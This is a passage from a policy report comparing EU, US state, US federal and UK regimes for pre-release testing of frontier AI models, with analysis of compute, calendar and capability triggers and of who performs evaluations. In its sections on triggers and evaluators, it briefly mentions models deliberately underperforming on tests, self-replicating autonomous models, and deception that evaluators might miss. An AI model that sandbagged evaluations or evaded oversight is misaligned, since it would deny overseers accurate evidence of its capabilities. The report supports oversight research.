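In both states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Smaller companies that train frontier models need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send an early version to UK AISI or METR without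 first publishing a report.

Neither law names a test, a minimum testing period or a score that a model must not exceed. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties, and how it reviews the assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The laws therefore require a large developer to evaluate a model before release only to the extent that its own framework does.

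The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Whether the April update qualifies would depend on what the developer wrote in its framework, so two companies could release nearly identical updates but have to disclose different things.

These laws give the company policies described above some legal force, which they previously lacked. They also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep those policies vague, because a promise to test every four months is easier to break than one to test "as appropriate". The laws counter this slightly by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. New York also requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase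 missing from California's list.

Both states also cover internal use. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule if it notifies the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to a different schedule. Large developers in New York must also have a current disclosure statement on file with that office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not test results.

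In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns just over $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times more. Publicity and lawsuits may deter them more than the fine does.

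In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) defends California's general approach. Ziosi argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. California therefore trusts developers to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose their evidence, and lets public bodies check it. This approach has already spread to New York and Illinois, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. But California can check very little at release, because officials get a summary of the tests and SB 53 doesn't entitle them to examine the model. Ziosi concedes that the state will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

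California may also revise the law's compute and revenue thresholds. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, and must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether anyone other than the developer can verify that it does.

### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has no compute threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns only cyber capability, on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unusual skill at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring that capability. A model whose cyber capability exceeds a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency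 (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify and must consult other officials.

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure. The order bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

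The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public release may come weeks later. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three possible gaps in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The briefing also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models could attract attackers. Because the order concerns hacking, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking.

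### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House would not disclose who else had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the large companies that had read the rules, because the government had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not answer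 questions such as which models it covers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order, which it interprets as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a given model meets it, with no technically qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. The NSA might miss a dangerous model because its tests were poor, or delay a harmless one because its threshold was too low. In either case, neither the developer nor the public could compare the result with the rule.

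There is a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. Published hacking tasks tend to end up in training data, which ruins them as tests. Foreign governments could also learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA and how well it can measure them. The order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections for the models that developers hand over, and companies would be unlikely to share their models without these protections.

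But these reasons apply to the test questions, the scoring and the models. They don't explain why the government has withheld the procedure, which, as Constantin reported, isn't classified. Without revealing any tests, officials could publish who may apply, how long a decision takes and whether a developer can appeal.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise that would leave the benchmarks classified. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluation standards, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers, but they do depend on the government, and several work for the agencies whose methods they would check. They would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

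### Whether developers can refuse

Formally, a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. Just Security, a legal-analysis site, argued in June that the order couldn't lawfully have made participation mandatory because it cites no statute authorising this. The site also argued that courts would quickly block any attempt.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The broader launch followed in July with the administration's approval.

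Critics with very different politics concluded that the scheme was not really voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called it "voluntary" in name only. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed the order concluded that the prediction had come true. In October, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, had said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

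The events of June show that the government can take a frontier model off the market without using the framework, and any company deciding whether to volunteer a model will know that. They don't show that the framework is compulsory, because the agencies hadn't finished writing it, the export controls came from separate legal powers, and no NSA finding is known to have prompted them. A developer that refuses access breaks no rule in the order, but it can't be sure of avoiding a penalty, and it can't look up what would count as cooperation.

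On 4 November, Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the task force would soon set out all the laws and regulations that apply to AI companies (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). In late November, *United States*, a summary of the rules by the lawyer Tam, still described the federal approach as largely voluntary, including the White House accord that six companies signed in September. Several bills in Congress would make pre-deployment evaluations mandatory, but none had become law.

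### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Federal testing predates the order. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In its May announcement, CAISI wrote that the agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations.

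CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, which is good evidence that the agreements lead to real tests. The announcement doesn't name the models or specify how many of the evaluations took place before release.

The announcement also gives no compute threshold, capability level or deadline that would trigger a test. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. If a developer released a model without CAISI testing it, outsiders might never find out, and they would have no rule to hold the developer to.

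CAISI also has a role in the order's framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The article relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to the White House. An official there cited problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. The centre has stopped publishing its reports, so the public couldn't easily tell which was happening.

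### The dispute over who tests first

The British government has no statutory right to test a frontier model before release. UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, nearly all of them American. This left it vulnerable to a decision made in Washington in September 2026.

The first sign was a letter published that month, in which UK AISI disclosed that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a senior US official's explanation that the developers are American and that this had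 been "our policy with every new frontier model".

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government played down the request and said the two countries were still working closely together.

The request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. But if a developer is in a hurry to release and the US review takes up all the time before launch, UK AISI gets the model on the same day as everyone else.

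The US has some reason to make UK AISI wait. A government that believes a model can break into protected systems may want to know how dangerous it is before anyone abroad gets a copy or access. But UK AISI is much better funded than its US counterpart, and a second team with different methods can find what the first one missed. Making UK AISI wait also does little to reduce the risk to the US if the model is about to go on sale to the public anyway.

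On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

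That is weaker confirmation than the headlines suggested. The September request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. Neither company nor the White House had responded to Reuters when it reported the reversal, and ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI lost access in general. Narayan did say on the record that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the newest models. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

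### One model under each regime

Suppose one of the five developers with a CAISI agreement uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public, including in the EU, on 1 April.

| Regime | Does it reach this model? | What is due before release | If the developer does nothing |
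|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes; the model has three times the compute needed for the presumption | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it; a full risk assessment; a Model Report by release in the EU; outside testing, unless exempt | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible restriction or withdrawal |
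| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No; the threshold is above 10^26 | No transparency report | No penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the NSA finds that it passes the classified threshold | If the developer agrees, up to 30 days of government access before 1 March | No penalty in the order, but export controls are possible |
| CAISI agreement | It can | Testing on terms that the announcement doesn't specify | No penalty that the announcement mentions |
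| UK AISI agreement | If the developer shares it | Access before release, by agreement | No legal penalty |

In the EU, the exemption for similarly safe models probably wouldn't apply to cyber risk, because the new model would score higher than any reference model on hacking benchmarks. It might still apply to biological risk. If some of the trusted partners are in the EU, the Model Report could be due on 1 March, since even a limited commercial release may count as placing the model on the market.

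In the US, a full 30-day review would start on 30 January. The developer would have to approach the government before then, because the NSA must first decide whether the model is covered. If the US again insisted on going first, UK AISI would have to fit its tests into what was left of February and March.

California and New York would not require a report on this model, however good it was at hacking. Both states also count compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a report could become required if the developer added more than 7 × 10^25 FLOP, over twice what it had already used.

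Of these governments, only the EU would legally require an evaluation, because of the model's training compute. If the developer had reached the same hacking ability with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU's presumption would not apply either, and no law in the table would require anyone to test the model before release unless the Commission designated it individually. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that was very poor at hacking would fall under the laws of the EU and both states, but not under the executive order.

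## Whether compute, time or capability can show which models need testing

Rules that use training compute as a stand-in for danger will always miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, so the question is whether another trigger would make fewer errors. Most published work on this consists of arguments and calculations, supported by estimates from experiments run for other purposes. This work can identify gaps in a rule, but it gives little indication of how often the rule misses a dangerous model.

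### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) link training compute to risk through three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect.

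They still prefer compute as a first filter, mainly for practical reasons. Developers plan expensive training runs carefully and can estimate the compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its training data. Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark, but with a given set of algorithms, the developer can't cut compute without making the model worse.

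Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list much the same advantages. They conclude that a threshold should only prompt further scrutiny and needs a mechanism for updating it.

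Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that critics underestimate the cost of regulating by dangerous capabilities alone, which would require every startup to pay for evaluations of every new model, even though nearly all would be harmless. The article recommends testing only models above a compute threshold, restricting them only if the tests find something, and raising the threshold when a generation of models turns out to be safe. This works best for abilities that no model has yet, since those will probably appear first in the largest models. It works less well a year or two later, when smaller models have caught up, and the article doesn't address that problem.

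### The case against it

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that develops language models, argues that compute is becoming less closely tied to capability. Cleaner data, better architectures and techniques applied after pretraining can all improve a model with little extra compute. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

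That comparison is weaker than it looks, because parameters measure a model's size, not the compute used to train it. Training a small model on a lot of data can take more compute than training a larger one on less. Falcon was also the older model. Transformer replies that the leading language models of any period have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Progress over time is a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But hardware also gets cheaper (Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years), so more small firms can afford to exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only a handful of models above 10^25 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*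 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the number at around 20 by the end of 2024. A threshold kept at a tenth of the largest model's compute would keep the number of covered developers small, but as it rose, it would eventually exempt models as capable as those it once covered.

Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate how much training compute a developer can save while keeping a model's abilities:

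- Reusing an existing model, for example by distilling it into a smaller one, can save up to about a factor of ten.
- Expanding a trained model into a larger one, instead of starting again, saves 20–76%.
- Using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute at run time, when the model answers a question, usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute.

For fine-tuning, they found a small but statistically significant gain of about 2% once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore suggest counting fine-tuning towards a threshold when it exceeds 15% of that compute. They warn that these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

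If distillation cuts training compute by the full factor of ten, a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay well below the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for this saving when they calculate the student's compute. This would close the loophole if the developer disclosed how it made the model, but it would overstate the abilities of students that gained less from distillation.

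Heim and Koessler doubt that post-training makes compute much less useful for deciding which models need testing. They estimate that known techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they expect later techniques to arrive gradually and not to let a model skip several generations. They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much. This advice has aged badly because it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and whose developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

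Run-time compute is harder to fit into a threshold. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold and the earlier US one do not count it, and argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with enough repeated attempts or longer reasoning, do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that many techniques reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual run-time compute might waste most of it. The paper therefore suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra run-time compute.

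A trigger based on run-time compute would be difficult to apply. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that the effects of run-time compute vary with the task and the model, and that several parties can run the same agent without knowing about one another. Nobody can know before release how much run-time compute users will use, either. It seems more practical to use training compute to decide which models get tested, and then give the testers plenty of run-time compute.

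Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a biology model, used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk. But officials would first have to notice the model themselves, because it falls below the threshold meant to flag such models.

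### How often a compute trigger fires

Developers' own policies have used multiples of effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows r-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of r^t, so the developer reaches a trigger set at k times the last evaluated level when r^t = k. This gives

t = ln(k) / ln(r) years.

Heim and Koessler put the growth of raw training compute at about fourfold a year. If better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.25, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. A developer that made each ninefold gain in six months would reach 81-fold in a year. The ninefold and 81-fold figures are only illustrations.

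| Trigger | Fourfold yearly growth (raw compute only) | Ninefold yearly growth | 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.0 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4x | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6x | 15.5 months | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A fourfold trigger therefore doesn't set a fixed time between evaluations. If the speed of progress doubles on this logarithmic scale, from ninefold to 81-fold over the same period, the interval halves. A rule based on raw FLOP responds more slowly than one based on effective compute because it doesn't count algorithmic improvements.

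The formula assumes smooth growth, but growth comes in jumps when developers train new models. A developer that pretrains one model a year at the ninefold rate goes from E to 9E and passes 4E during a training run. To test on schedule, it has to evaluate checkpoints of the unfinished model. Anthropic described something like this soon after publishing its first policy, saying it tested "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

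Measuring effective compute is also difficult. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure of performance to use, or on when in a model's development to take it. They think effective compute suits a company's internal decisions but advise regulators against using it for now.

### What can use up the safety buffer

Anthropic's original fourfold trigger and sixfold buffer were a factor of 1.5 apart. A developer would cover that gap in about 2.2 months at ninefold yearly growth, or in about five weeks at 81-fold yearly growth.

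The margin has to cover everything that happens between evaluations apart from the measured fourfold increase. If g is the gain from post-training that the developer hasn't measured, and d is the growth in effective compute while the tests are under way, a buffer of b is large enough only if

k × g × d < b.

If an evaluation takes six weeks and training continues at the ninefold rate, d is about 1.29, which leaves room for an unmeasured gain of only 16%. A new way of using tools that doubled effective compute would put the model at more than 8E before testing finished, well past the sixfold limit.

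Only part of Heim and Koessler's figure of 5 to 20 times for post-training counts against this buffer, though the full figure would exceed it. Testers have usually applied many of the known techniques already, so only the gains they missed and those discovered since the last test use up the margin. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators leave about a factor of ten for future post-training improvements when they set a threshold. Even a tenfold buffer would be slightly too small for the example above, since 4 × 2 × 1.29 is 10.3.

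A developer could instead shorten the step. With a twofold trigger and a sixfold buffer, the same doubling and six weeks of testing would bring the model to about 5.2E, but this would require roughly twice as many evaluations. These calculations all depend on knowing that the danger begins no earlier than 6E, which tests on today's model don't establish, as Anthropic found in 2024.

### Calendar triggers

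A calendar trigger doesn't require measuring compute or capability, but the amount of progress between test dates varies. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months. At 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold in six months. A sixfold buffer would cover the threefold growth if post-training added less than a factor of two, but it would not cover the ninefold growth.

When a developer has both a compute trigger and a time trigger, the rate of compute growth determines which comes first. If a fourfold compute trigger and a six-month interval start from the same evaluation, and growth is steady, the compute trigger comes first only when compute grows more than 16-fold a year. Anthropic's original policy used a three-month interval, which raises that threshold to 256-fold a year. Its compute trigger would therefore rarely have come first, except when a large training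 run produced a sudden jump.

A developer could shorten the interval between evaluations whenever progress sped up, but it would then have to measure progress, which a calendar trigger was meant to make unnecessary.

### The circularity of capability triggers

It is hard to tell which models are dangerous without testing them, so the most natural rule, to test the models that seem dangerous, would be difficult to apply.

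The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the Forum's member companies largely agree on one threshold for biology: whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. It says developers should mainly use this threshold to decide whether to do further risk assessments or add safeguards, so the threshold is partly a trigger for evaluation. But to know whether a model has reached it, a developer must find out how much the model helps novices. The Forum suggests using several kinds of evidence because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive.

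Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same problem. They covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above a compute threshold, so a developer would have had to measure its model's capabilities to find out whether the bill required it to do so. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but acceptable in such a fast-changing field.

A short screening test, like OpenAI's Scalable Evaluations, makes the circularity manageable, but a capability trigger always depends on some condition that people can check without an evaluation. If every new model gets the short test, the trigger is the release of a new model, and capability determines only how thorough the testing is. If some models are exempt, the developer needs another criterion, such as compute, to decide which ones.

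Developers also have to choose a pass mark. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis from a policy think tank, quotes an early Anthropic boundary for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. A model reached it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, each in at least one attempt in ten. With ten tasks, a model that solved five of them 10% of the time and never solved the others would reach the boundary with an overall success rate of 5%. A model that always solved four tasks and never solved the other six would stay below it with a success rate of 40%. This makes sense if the danger comes from having a wide range of skills, but it could miss a model that is extremely good at the few that matter. IAPS objected that such a boundary is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

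A screening test also stops being useful once every new model passes it, as Anthropic found in biology. Heim and Koessler add that companies can choose favourable tests and that a model might underperform on purpose, so capability scores are easier to manipulate than a FLOP count.

### Whether warning signs come early enough

Screening tests and safety buffers are most useful if some harmless, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines this assumption through argument rather than experiment. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

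An early ability gives reliable warning of a dangerous one only if the dangerous one requires it. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a backdoor in complicated software, so a programming test gives some warning of that. For many other dangers, nobody knows which abilities have to come first. The early and dangerous abilities might also improve together because of some third factor, in which case the warning would arrive at the same time as the danger.

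Even when the early ability is necessary for the dangerous one, the gap between them must be large enough for a test to fall within it. Suppose the dangerous ability appears at G times the effective compute of the early one, and the developer tests at every k-fold increase in effective compute. If G is at least k, a test always falls within the gap. If G is smaller, and the early ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls within the gap is ln(G)/ln(k). With fourfold steps, that chance is 50% for a twofold gap and 29% for a 1.5-fold gap.

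The developer also needs time to act on a warning. At ninefold yearly growth, the gap would have to be at least 4 × 1.73, or about sevenfold, to guarantee three months for work on safeguards. This assumes that the test works perfectly and that development continues during those three months. If the developer paused, a fourfold gap would be enough.

Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way evaluators score a test. Heim and Koessler note that if evaluators mark each answer only as right or wrong, a model that improves steadily can seem to acquire a skill suddenly. Partial credit could reveal the improvement earlier, though they consider it hard to find the right continuous measure.

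The assumption seems more plausible for misuse by people than for models that act on their own. Experts can study the steps someone would need to take to make a weapon, then test a model on the difficult ones. An autonomous model might find a route that doesn't involve those steps, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to rule this out.

Anthropic's ambiguous biology results are consistent with the quick tests having given an early warning, but don't confirm it. The slower studies may instead have missed a danger that already existed.

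Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would be useful, but the halt is harder to defend as a general rule. They also argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about future models, so their rule, if applied strictly, would stop most frontier development regardless of test results.

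### Combining the triggers

A developer could run a short screening test before every release or substantial update. It would do a full evaluation after a high score on that test, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months, whichever came first. The six-month limit would restrict how long unmeasured improvements could build up. The compute trigger would cover a large training run that finished between scheduled evaluations, and the screening test would cover a distilled model or an update with new tools. A regulator could exempt developers whose models all fall below some level of training compute, which would excuse most small firms from testing.

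The exemption recreates the problem of small but dangerous models. Lower thresholds for particular fields would help with some of them. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, low enough to cover a model of ESM3's size. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such thresholds make sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so the thresholds would apply to a great many laboratories. There is also less evidence that compute predicts what these tools can do.

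Extra triggers also don't help when they share a weakness. If nobody knows how to bring out an ability, the screening test and the full evaluation may both miss it. The four-fold step and the six-month interval both rely on the same guess about how far away the danger is. None of these triggers applies when a user runs an unchanged model on a single problem with a hundred times the run-time compute the testers used. Developers would need to monitor use after release to notice that.

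## What published records show about who tests models and for how long

System cards are the main public record of who evaluated a model, and researchers have begun to count what developers report in them. These counts can show how often system cards name an outside evaluator, but they provide little information about how much work went into each test, and they miss undisclosed tests.

### How much of the testing is internal

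*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outside evaluators, or just over two per system card. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards.

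The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks compiles from public documents and a company survey, names many of them:

- For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the cybersecurity firm Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI.
- For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind used Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis.
- For Muse Spark, Meta listed eight organisations, again including Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, though some of them helped to design and interpret biosecurity tests.
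- xAI's card for Grok 4.1 didn't specify any outside testing, and the index found no public mention of it for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned none.

Because Apollo tests models from three companies, it can compare them. But if its methods miss a kind of deception, they may miss it in all three companies' models.

The 68% figure is a share of the number of evaluations, so it doesn't reflect how much work each one took. Suppose a system card cites six automated benchmarks that each took an employee one day, and one outside evaluation that took four people three weeks. Internal testing would then make up 86% of the evaluations but only 9% of the working days. Actual effort could just as easily be skewed toward internal testing, since developers also run long studies that each count as one evaluation.

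Incomplete disclosure also distorts the figure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include. OpenAI also said that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave certain CAISI and UK AISI tests as examples. The count therefore probably misses some government testing, which makes outside testing look rarer than it is. The count also leaves out models that have no system card. Developers that don't publish a card may well not have hired outside evaluators either, so leaving out their models probably makes outside testing look more common than it is.

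A study's findings also depend on which documents it examines. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources from third parties, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial. A study of system cards alone would have missed any third-party work that developers didn't cite.

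### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, AI Lab Watch wrote that METR did not routinely test models before release, contrary to a common belief. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then. AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case of a developer giving outside evaluators early access for dangerous-capability tests, and it listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's current practice as "nothing". In the one case it found, Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups that apparently included UK AISI, but the groups got a version with its safety training in place and couldn't fine-tune it.

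AI Lab Watch didn't count external red-teaming, which the developers did use. It roughly describes a red-teamer as a subject expert who probes a model for about ten hours, and an evaluation team as a group that runs tests it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. Some of the apparent growth since 2024 could come from counting red-teaming as evaluation.

Most of the growth looks real, though. By June 2026, three of the largest developers were each naming several specialist evaluators for a single model. In May, METR (2026) announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test their best internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public information. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

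The supply of evaluators has grown more slowly than demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private organisations, many focused on particular risks, and a few government agencies. If several developers plan releases for the same month, they are likely to want the same few teams.

Outside testing can also come late, even when it happens before public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests after the company had deployed the model broadly to its own staff, so the tests were not really pre-deployment for the risks of internal use. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal deployment.

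### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluators' funding to a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The funding was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance, and in some cases a developer funded an organisation that helped evaluate its models.

Few foundations or governments pay for this work, so some concentration of funding is to be expected in a young field, and chance is a low bar for comparison. The result suggests that the field is fragile, because several evaluators could lose funding at once if one large funder left. It doesn't show that any evaluator softened its findings.

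Developers' payments raise a more direct concern. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, which some decline, and also gives them free credits for using its models. It says no payment depends on the results. In its survey answers, it listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. It listed Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular only as having no governance ties, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that it has paid them. Google DeepMind also pays evaluators for their time and says the payments don't depend on their conclusions.

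METR has gone furthest in avoiding payment from developers for evaluating their models. Its founder, Barnes, wrote that it had not accepted money from frontier developers for this work. This makes hiring harder, because METR must compete with those developers on pay for the same people.

Other organisations' ties are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds and runs benchmarks, voluntarily publishes a list of its larger paid engagements. It developed the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI and later audited the data, and it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind. Its listed clients also include the evaluator METR and a regulator, the EU AI Office. If an evaluator publishes no such list, a researcher mapping its funding may miss a tie.

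Payment from the developer alone is a poor reason to dismiss an evaluator's result. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and an evaluator that refuses payment still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. For pre-deployment work at OpenAI, it also needs approval before publishing. An unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back may have much the same reason to be tactful as a paid one.

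### How long evaluators get

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get much less time, and cited the single week evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

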